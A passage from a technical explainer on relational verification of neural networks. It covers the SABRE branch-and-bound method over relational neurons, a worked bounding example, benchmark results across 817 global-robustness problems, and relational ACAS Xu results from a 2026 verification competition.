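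In the small network, over its usual box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], y₂ can change by at most 0.2 when each input changes by at most 0.1. A verifier that bounds the two copies separately does not use the fact that their inputs are close. Each copy's y₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the verifier allows a difference of 2, even if both ranges are exact.

### Splitting on differences

A better method tracks the difference between corresponding neurons. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call this difference a relational neuron. Let Δz be the change in a ReLU's input between the two runs and Δh the change in its output. Then Δh always lies between 0 and Δz. An earlier verifier, RaVeN, encloses the possible pairs between two lines. If Δz lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line is

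Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

In the small network, let a and b be the changes in x₁ and x₂. Then Δz₁ = a + b and Δz₂ = a − b, and both lie in [−0.2, 0.2]. Adding the two upper lines gives

Δh₁ + Δh₂ ≤ (Δz₁ + Δz₂)/2 + 0.2 = a + 0.2,

which is at most 0.3. This is far better than 2, but it isn't enough to prove a limit of, say, 0.25.

The tool of Fukuda and colleagues, SABRE, adds branch and bound. It splits on the sign of Δz instead of the sign of a neuron in one copy. Three cases complete the proof here:

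- If Δz₁ ≤ 0, then Δh₁ ≤ 0, and Δh₂ is at most 0.2.
- If Δz₁ ≥ 0 and Δz₂ ≤ 0, then Δh₂ ≤ 0, and Δh₁ is at most 0.2.
- If both are at least 0, the sum is at most Δz₁ + Δz₂ = 2a, which is at most 0.2.

Swapping the two runs gives the same limit for a decrease. To choose the next split, SABRE extends the BaBSR rule to relational neurons.

Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 global-robustness problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The networks have between 305 and 9,518 neurons. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved, and how many more it solved with each kind of splitting. The column for individual neurons gives the better result from two versions for each set of problems.

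| Networks | Problems | RaVeN | Added by splitting individual neurons | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 102 | 204 |

SABRE raised the total by 204, from 115 to 319, or 39% of the problems. A version that chose relational neurons at random added 116, so both the kind of split and the choice of neuron matter.

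The exception is CIFAR-10, where individual splits did better overall. When the two inputs could differ by only 1/256, individual splits added 16 problems and SABRE added five. At 3/256, individual splits added four and SABRE added eight. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of individual splits to the narrow differences, which leave little for a relational split to remove, and to the large number of unstable neurons in this network.

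SABRE is also incomplete. Even after fixing the sign of every Δz, it may establish only that Δh lies between 0 and Δz, because the exact value depends on whether each copy's neuron is on. Splitting on both kinds of neuron could help, but the paper leaves this to future work.

The region described as "global" differs between networks. For ACAS Xu, it comes from the aircraft's operating ranges. For the image classifiers, it is a box around a single photograph or digit with a radius of at most 12/256, and the two inputs being compared may differ by at most 3/256. The image proofs therefore have much of the same narrow coverage as local robustness proofs.

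### Relational benchmarks in the competition

The 2026 competition included two sets of relational problems about ACAS Xu, each with 50 instances. VNN-LIB 2.0 made these possible by allowing several networks in one query. Ladner and colleagues publish the results without describing the properties, but the names suggest that one set compares networks with the same structure and different weights, and that the other tests monotonicity.

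| Tool | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Monotonic: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | no result | no result | 50 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in the isomorphic set. This is encouraging for comparisons between networks, although the networks tested have only 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. PyRAT's developers attribute its results to zonotopes, which can track relations between inputs and between networks.

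Every monotonic instance has a counterexample, so that set measures only how well tools find violations. The older nn4sys benchmark gives some evidence of how well they prove properties. It includes monotonicity and error limits for database estimators and video streaming, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances.
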